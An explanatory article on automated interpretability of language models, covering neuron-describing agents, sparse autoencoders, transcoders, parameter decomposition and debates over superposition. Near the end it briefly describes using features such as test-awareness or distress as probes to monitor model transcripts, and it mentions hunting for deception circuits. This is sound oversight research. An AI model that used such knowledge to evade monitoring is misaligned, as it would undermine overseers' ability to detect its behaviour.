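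### How agents go wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human supervision because it tended to favour evidence for its current guess and to draw conclusions from only a few images. They partly addressed this by letting MAIA have another copy of GPT-4V, which had not seen the earlier experiments, describe the images. MAIA's tools also failed at times. For example, the image generator might include a flag when MAIA requested a flagpole without one, and MAIA would then base its reasoning on a failed experiment.

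Evaluating agents has its own problems, which Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits from published research and asked it to explain what each attention head or MLP layer in them does. The agent considered 3 to 5 hypotheses at a time. It could look at what a head attends to, project internal values onto the vocabulary, or replace a part's output with its output from a different prompt. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of the human researchers.

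The agent often agreed with the experts. But a one-shot version of Claude, which received a fixed batch of results and could not run experiments, agreed with them about as often. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or this kind of comparison could not detect what they added.

Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles without running anything. During the experiment, Claude had given no sign of recognising the task, and it mostly avoided the published terms. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

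To test whether the Claude agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled numbers into the experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. The drop shows that the agent was not just reciting from memory, but its steady accuracy before that point could have come from memory or from an ability to find the pattern despite the noise.

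The experts' answers were not always right either. Published work describes one head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, since the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time on 150 ordinary texts. An agent that copied the published answer would have scored better than one that reported its own results.

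Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts'. The test cannot check whether the descriptions of the heads are correct.

### From what activates a neuron to what it causes

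Most of these agents experiment by varying the input. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can also strengthen a feature and watch the model's output, but by default it doesn't use this test to choose between descriptions. The agents therefore usually give a better account of when a part fires, but don't establish what effect it has. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences.

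Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how much this matters and tried two remedies. The first multiplies a neuron's output vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the words whose scores it raises or lowers most. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to process any text. The second holds the neuron at a high activation while the model processes 32 short random texts, and records which words' scores change most. In both cases, a describer turns the list of words into a phrase.

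Describing a feature can require knowing both what text activates it and how it affects the model's output. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put each description through two tests. In the firing test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five activate it more on average. In the effect test, the researchers amplify the neuron while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two other neurons picked at random. A judge model then reads the description and picks the set of texts that it fits. These are the pass rates for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

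| Basis of the description | Firing test (chance: about 50%) | Effect test (chance: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 86% | 37% |
| Choi and colleagues' descriptions | 90% | 39% |
| Words that the output vector promotes | 71% | 46% |
| Words that change under amplification | 74% | 44% |
| Descriptions from texts and both word lists, joined | 85% | 45% |

The descriptions that best identified what fires a neuron were only slightly better than chance at identifying what it does. Output-based descriptions do better at this, but they still fail more often than they succeed. Some of these failures may come from the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. A single neuron makes only a small change to the residual stream, so its effect on a short text is hard to see. Output-based descriptions can also only capture effects that words in the vocabulary express. They work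 less well in early layers, whose output mostly feeds other layers, and a neuron that tracks a token's position in the text would be hard to describe this way.

Output-based descriptions can also help researchers find text that makes a feature fire. Some learned features, called "dead" features, never fire on the texts that researchers gathered. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these from Google's Gemma-2-2B and built new prompts from the words that each feature promotes. About 62% of the dead features in the residual stream fired on the new prompts, as did 9% of those in the MLP layers.

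### The price of a full catalogue

Choi and colleagues report a cost of $0.046 per neuron for both poles. For the whole Llama model, the describer processed 51 billion tokens for about $16,000, and the simulator used 2,891 hours of GPU time for about $5,200.

At Transluce's price, describing the 5.24 million neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would cost about $241,000, and describing the 253 million neurons of Kimi K3 would cost $11.6 million.

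Models have become cheaper since 2024. Doubleword, a company that sells access to open models, charges as little as $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen model could describe its own neurons for about $44,000 if it used as many tokens per neuron as Transluce did. Scoring the descriptions at the 2024 price would add $59,000, for a total of roughly $103,000. Nobody has shown that the Qwen model, which hasn't been trained to describe neurons, would match Transluce's trained describer, so its descriptions might be worse.

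Both estimates leave out the collecting step, as does Transluce's cost breakdown. That step would be harder for the Qwen model than for Llama because Qwen sends each token to only 8 of its 256 experts. The average neuron therefore processes one token in 32, and researchers would need 32 times as much text to give it as many chances to fire as a Llama neuron.

Agents cost far more. At the 14.2 tool calls per part that Haklay and colleagues recorded, describing the Qwen model's neurons would take about 74 million calls. At an illustrative $1 per neuron, agents would cost $5.2 million. EleutherAI's *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* suggests describing every part with cheap methods and using agents only where those descriptions disagree. Describing learned features would cost even more, since there are usually many more of them than neurons. *Automatically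 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that models the size of Llama's 70-billion and 405-billion-weight versions could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features to explain.

Even so, $100,000 to $250,000 is a small sum for an AI company. It would buy a descriptive phrase for each of 10.5 million neuron poles. Those phrases might predict firing about as well as Transluce's did for Llama, where the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.61 on passages chosen mostly because the neuron fires strongly on them. Predictions with that correlation account for about 37% of the variation in activations (0.61 squared).

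The catalogue would do little to predict what happens when someone removes a neuron. Transluce's descriptions passed the effect test 39% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and in that test a judge only has to recognise the effect of amplifying a neuron, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing one. Adding the words that each output vector promotes would take very little compute and help somewhat.

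The catalogue would be only a starting point for explaining a neuron's role or accounting for the whole model. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions do not cover how a model makes decisions or how one part's output produces another's. The descriptions do provide a searchable index. Choi and colleagues used theirs to find neurons with Bible-related descriptions that were active on text with no biblical content, which gave them a specific place to look for the cause of an error.

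## Why did researchers stop studying neurons and learn new parts instead?

When GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored only 0.15 on average in 2023, many researchers already suspected that neurons were the wrong parts to describe. Shone and Dunlap list three observations that had turned the field away from neurons: a single neuron often fires on many unrelated inputs, a model's way of representing a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, appear to involve many neurons at once. The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation for the first observation and fitted well with the third. It also suggested training a second model to separate the overlapping features.

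### How three features fit into two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition does occur in very small networks. Their network takes a list of feature values x, squeezes it into a shorter vector h, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a set of adjustable constants. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′.

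If there are three features and h has only two dimensions, the three directions can't all be at right angles. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. So when only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two unwanted values, called interference, to zero, and the network recovers the list exactly.

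When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reading is the sum of 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the other, so the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and h is zero, so the network recovers none of them.

This arrangement works better the less often features are active together. Suppose, for simplicity, that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the others. With b at zero, the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output the third feature's average value, for an error of p − p². If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If each is active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The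 errors are equal when p is one third.

Without the ReLU, the −0.5 readings would remain as errors whenever a feature was active, and storing more features than dimensions never improves a purely linear network. In the experiments, networks with a ReLU stored only the most important features when features were active most of the time. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them, arranged in opposed pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

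A large model has room for far more features than a toy network. Two random directions in the 2,048-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.02, so the stream could hold many more than 2,048 features with slight interference between any two. Language also seems suited to storing features this way, because most topics are absent from most sentences. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, but they warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results. They chose the toy network's features themselves, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

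Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons, either. Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid superposition by training models with very sparse activity, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. After these results, the researchers gave up on building clean networks and concentrated on untangling finished ones. (Cammarata has since argued that superposition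 was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence.)

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the activations of another model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write theirs in two steps, where x is a vector of activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

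x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

In the first step, each feature i measures x along its own direction eᵢ and is active if the result, after adding a constant, is positive. In the second, the autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up the output directions dᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant vector c. The set of features is known as a dictionary. It usually has many more features than x has numbers, so there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. The training loss decides among them:

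loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each vector with only a few features. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so an automated describer has to work that out afterwards, as it would for a neuron.

A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input, it usually takes what enters an MLP layer and predicts what comes out (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². A transcoder can therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder lists which features are present at one point in the model. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another, so researchers can follow influence from feature to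 feature, and attribution graphs build on this. Attention needs a different design because it moves information between token positions. To replace all of GPT-2's layers, nuppal uses one kind of transcoder for the MLP layers, a second for which positions the attention heads attend to, and a third for the information they move.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied an autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. One of its features fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. No neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity most resembles the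 feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded an Arabic feature whose activations correlated with the first feature's at 0.91.

To see whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, since many neurons make sense only at their highest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Claude, working from automated descriptions, also recognised which words a feature promotes 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

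Templeton and colleagues then showed that the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many features responded to a concept in several languages, and some also responded to images of it, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

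Many of the features were dead, however, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Dictionary | Dead features | Features that fired (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Amodei cited more than 30 million features as a sign of progress, but that figure seems to include every feature in the largest dictionary. The number known to do anything is closer to 12 million, though some of the inactive features may respond to very rare topics. All the features come from one point in the model, so even a perfect description of each would leave out what the other layers compute.

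### What gets lost in reconstruction

Whatever an autoencoder fails to rebuild is missing from the explanation. Bricken and colleagues measured how much was missing by feeding the rebuilt activations back into their model. Activations rebuilt from 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and those rebuilt from 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. These figures sound high partly because they are measured against removing the layer entirely.

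A harsher way to measure the error is by how much training it undoes. OpenAI's researchers replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute, according to Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. By that standard, an explanation based on the autoencoder's features would describe a much weaker model than GPT-4.

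However, this measure magnifies small errors, because the last improvements in training take the most compute. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the dictionary missed nine-tenths of what GPT-4 learned. But the abilities that appear late in training may be the ones that most need explaining, and larger dictionaries recover them slowly. Bricken and colleagues expected each further gain to take more and more features.

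### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. One large dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. This is called feature splitting, and it makes it hard to say how many parts a model has.

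Some splits reveal real distinctions. Of the three base64 features, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has some ideal set of features grouped in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises what a larger one would show in detail.

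But the training loss also favors splitting, regardless of which features the network stores. In the triangle example, two features active together at strength 1 produce the vector (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Representing it with the two real features incurs a penalty of 2λ. Adding a new feature for the combination reduces the penalty to λ, even though the network stores no such feature. With enough spare capacity, an autoencoder could learn a narrow feature for every common combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of active features in their transcoders grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and a geometric check indicated that the additional features were splits of old ones.

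In a related fault called absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some cases it should cover, and a more specific feature fires on them instead. The Arabic feature seems to be an example. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Someone looking at both features would see the whole pattern, but someone using only the first to detect Arabic would miss one of the most common elements of the language. They could not tell this from a description such as "Arabic script".

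In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features to test whether autoencoders could recover them. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance, slightly above the minimum of 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. Artificial data may be harder or easier to untangle than a language model's activations, but the result means that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts.

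### Features of a model that learned nothing

If a description method finds meaningful parts in a trained network, it should do worse on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on both the original and randomized models, and asked a Llama model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder. Each description was scored by how well the Llama model could use it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar. The method did fail, as it should, when the researchers replaced the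 model's usual representation of each token with fresh random noise.

The most likely reason is that a random network still preserves some of the structure of its input. A rare word produces a distinctive pattern of activity, an autoencoder learns a feature for that pattern, and a describer correctly labels the feature as firing on that word. The description can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

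Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. Features of the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few, while those of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also larger in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, and they found little they could interpret apart from features for single tokens. So autoencoders can find things that a model learned, but a high average score for the descriptions doesn't show that they have. The same is true of any catalogue of parts judged only by how well its descriptions predict firing.

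### Simpler methods often win

If dictionaries find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting a concept in the model's activations and steering the model towards it. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared methods for both tasks on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best, followed by further training. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

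Wrong labels may explain part of the failure at steering. AxBench took its concepts from existing automated descriptions of the features, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on what makes a part fire reveal little about its effects. A feature with the wrong label would fail the steering test even if it had a clear effect. This doesn't explain the poor results at detection, which depends on when a feature fires.

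Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the harmful-intent test that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against autoencoders. The test included requests unlike those used to build the detector. The simple baseline that beat the autoencoders was a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. It takes little compute and uses no dictionary.

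*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether a dictionary of readable concepts could help detectors in harder conditions. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve the results. They also seemed useful for finding misleading patterns in data and spotting badly labelled datasets, but the researchers then got similar results without them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they "were initially tricked by promising results" and that the advantage kept disappearing when they looked for a strong baseline.

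These experiments mostly start with a concept already chosen. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of harmful intent, and it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Autoencoders need no labels, so the strongest case for using them is to discover new concepts, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* does not rule out other uses. Still, detecting a known concept should have been among the easier tests. If an autoencoder had isolated "harmful intent" as a single part, it should have matched a probe trained on examples.

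### Are features the right parts?

Better training might fix some of these faults. A more basic objection is that even an accurate list of features may be the wrong kind of account. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. Similar features appear in separately trained models, which is evidence that the features are not just an accident of one autoencoder, but two models trained on the same text would share patterns that come from the text.

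Features also describe what a network represents, but not how its weights produce it. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts, and notes that reading the thoughts does not immediately explain the computations behind them. A transcoder comes closer to explaining them, but it replaces the network's calculation with a different one that gives similar results on the training texts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or how the model will act on other kinds of text.

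Even with a perfect set of features, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expect the connections between features to remain in superposition. All the features write to and read from the same residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so unrelated features will have connections that look meaningful, like the −0.5 in the triangle. Some of these "interference weights" do nothing and others do harm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that never fired together in millions of tokens. In earlier work on a toy model, Olah and his colleagues suggested that explaining a network as a whole may depend on being able to ignore such weights.

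### Taking apart the weights

Some developers of sparse autoencoders, including Lee Sharkey, now try to divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. Their first method was attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Sharkey explains in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025). It represented each part as a set of weights as large as the whole model, so it was practical only for toy networks. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses much smaller parts. Other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody used it on a whole language model.

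The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, came out in May 2026. It treats each weight matrix W as a sum of simple subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Like a neuron, a subcomponent measures how much of the input x lies along a direction v and adds a proportional amount of a direction u to the output, but these directions can extend across many neurons or several attention heads. An extra term contains whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the total equals the original matrix exactly.

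A second network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each subcomponent is for each token. Training pushes these estimates down, so that each token needs as few subcomponents as possible. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unnecessary ones are weakened or removed in any combination. This is stricter than only testing what happens when they are all removed at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing one doesn't, so VPD counts both as necessary. There are too many combinations to try, so an optimiser searches for the ones that do the most damage, which is why the method is called "adversarial".

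The rule also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow versions. If VPD did this and marked only one version as necessary, the optimiser could switch on all the others too, and their combined output would be far too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with four runs whose capacity ranged from half to four times that of the main run. All four used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, with about equally good reconstruction.

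The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million weights, of which 28 million are outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. VPD left those tables alone. It gave 9,972 subcomponents that did something, and an average token needed 205 of them. The quality of the result depends on what happens to the rest:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
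|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those rated above zero kept | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row comes closest to explaining the model with about 200 parts per token, and it still loses most of the value of training. That is slightly more than the 10% for GPT-4, and VPD replaced every layer while the autoencoder replaced only one, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison means little. The subcomponents also held up less well under a longer adversarial search. A standard measure of how far the model's predictions had moved rose from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

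VPD's results against transcoders were mixed. It reconstructed the model better for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no lead when both used the same objective. The two methods' parts were about equally easy to interpret. VPD's clearest advantage was in attention, where dictionaries have not worked well. Two subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, account for much of the model's tendency to attend to recent tokens, and they act across several heads. A catalogue with one entry per head would split this mechanism across several entries. There is also a little evidence that the subcomponents are useful for editing. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, found that performance improved once training was restricted to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

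The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". A commenter objected that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active much of the time. The reply was that VPD can find constantly active parts, since the pair for recent tokens is in use on over 96% of tokens. But it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that were all in use on every token. The method is also untested at scale. The model it was used on appears to be the largest that anyone has fully decomposed this way, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 1,250 times as many weights as the 28 million that VPD divided up, and Kimi K3 has 100,000 times as many.

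### What dictionaries are for in 2026

Dictionaries remain in wide use despite these results. Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features or directions in the residual stream, and few on neurons. Anthropic uses dictionaries mainly for investigation. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start with transcripts in which a model has behaved worryingly and look for features that were active at the time, such as ones for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or trace them in attribution graphs. The dictionary doesn't have to be complete for this, because one informative feature can be enough to start an inquiry.

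The number of features is still a practical problem. A short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many concern syntax or particular words. Three researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. They trained an ordinary dictionary and an averaged one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, then compared them on a conversation in which an AI assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The ordinary dictionary mainly returned features for digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the averaged one was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out a particular turn from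 ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, because the ordinary features often refer to specific words in the turn.

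## Was the evidence that neurons are tangled misread?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they believed that neurons were tangled, and two examples from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, did much to convince them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car feature that seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these readings were errors. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, mainly claims that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable building blocks, so researchers can study them directly, without a second model to untangle them first.

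Cammarata agrees with the superposition hypothesis that different things can share a neuron, but disagrees about why. He thinks that networks group related things, and that a grouping usually looks arbitrary because the researcher has missed the connection. If a network instead packed unrelated things together only to save space, many groupings would work almost equally well, so knowing what a neuron groups together would tell a researcher almost nothing. The difference matters for automated tools because a short description can often cover related things, while unrelated things need a list.

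### The neuron for cats and cars

The neuron is number 55 in a layer named 4e. One way to find out what such a neuron detects is feature visualisation, in which software repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the neuron's activation. But InceptionV1 learned from photographs that included a great many cats and dogs, and the software can raise the activation by adding whiskers or fur, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). A researcher who saw the resulting image would naturally take the neuron for an animal detector.

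Cammarata's team made two changes. They constrained the software to follow the path by which real photographs activate the neuron, and they also looked at what suppresses the neuron most strongly. They concluded that it detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. (InceptionV1's neurons are of the older type that passes on only positive results, so a round shape silences the neuron and sends nothing to later layers.)

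"V shapes" is a shorter description than "cat faces and the fronts of cars", and it also covers fireboats, which nobody would have predicted from the old one. A comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a similar case from physics. An observer who had never heard of entropy would call a part that tracked it polysemantic, because the part would respond both when a system got warmer and when two separate gases mixed.

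An imaginative observer can find a concept that covers almost any two things, but experiments could settle whether the new description fits this neuron. An agent like MAIA could edit a photograph to give a car a flat front, or show the network a plain V on a blank background. If the neuron didn't respond to the plain V but still responded to the flat-fronted car, the new description would be wrong too.

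### The car among the dogs

The second example mattered more to the theory because it seemed to show superposition in a real circuit. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a car feature that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" as a pattern across those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Superposition requires the network to read a feature back as well as store it, as in the triangle example. Some later neuron in InceptionV1 would therefore need weights that matched the car's pattern across the dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination.

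His team used AI agents to trace the circuit and to ablate parts of it. 雷峰网 reports that they found the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and has symmetrical sides. Feature visualisation had produced pictures of dogs because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars. The neurons send their signal to the circuits that classify dogs as well as to those that classify cars. Later layers therefore seem to receive information that something is facing forward, which is useful for recognising both.

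Cammarata says the car circuit is "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a circuit was a single mistake. But the lack of a second example is weaker evidence than it may seem, because researchers have traced few circuits of any kind in detail, and a code spread thinly across many neurons would be among the hardest to find.

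### Retraining the network

InceptionV1's early layers were fairly easy to read, but almost none of the neurons in its last layer were. The superposition hypothesis attributes this to a shortage of neurons. Cammarata says the network's design made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made them seem even harder to read.

To separate the two explanations, he retrained the network with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer are easily interpretable, and that the network is broadly legible throughout. Because the new network was the same size and learned from the same photographs, a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why the old one was so hard to read.

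Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If a lack of space made small networks mix unrelated things in the same neuron, their neurons should have been harder to read, but he says they were only less specific.

"Easily interpretable" is a judgement, so the figure depends on who judged the neurons and how strictly. Cammarata has put the network online, where anyone can look through its neurons. The last layer of an image classifier that works well is also a favourable place to find interpretable neurons. It comes just before the network assigns a category such as "sports car", so training pushes it towards concepts that people already have names for. The middle layers of a language model are not close to any such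 list of named categories.

In a harsher experiment, researchers cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features into the same neuron, this 48-fold cut should have made them do it. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons remained readable but covered more patterns. One, for curves and loops, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered several kinds of circle.

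Even this doesn't rule out superposition, because the theory doesn't predict it in every crowded layer. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features shared space only when they were seldom active, whereas curves and circles appear in most photographs. The experiment still counts against superposition, because a curve at one particular angle is rare at any one spot in an image. A layer full of rare and unrelated features would be a better test.

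*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), however, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found interpretable features that were not apparent from individual neurons, including curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features. This splitting fits Cammarata's view fairly well, since an autoencoder can divide a broad neuron into narrower features whether or not the things it responds to are related.

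The extra curve detectors are harder to dismiss. They suggest that the network represents some things with combinations of neurons. One possible explanation is that a curve halfway between two detectors' preferred angles partially activates both, and the autoencoder learns a feature for that pattern. The neurons involved would all be curve detectors, so unrelated features wouldn't be sharing neurons. But a catalogue with one entry per neuron would still lack an entry for the angle in between.

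Cammarata's own comparison favoured neurons, 雷峰网 reports, because features from an autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the neurons they came from. The article suggests that the features researchers have celebrated for years may be artefacts of the autoencoder. But one comparison in an image network can't show that this is true of Claude's features for particular concepts, which changed its behaviour when researchers strengthened them.

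### How a neuron grows

Cammarata proposes that many neurons seem to mix things arbitrarily but actually develop through *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts by detecting something simple, and as training continues it also responds to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". With more training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

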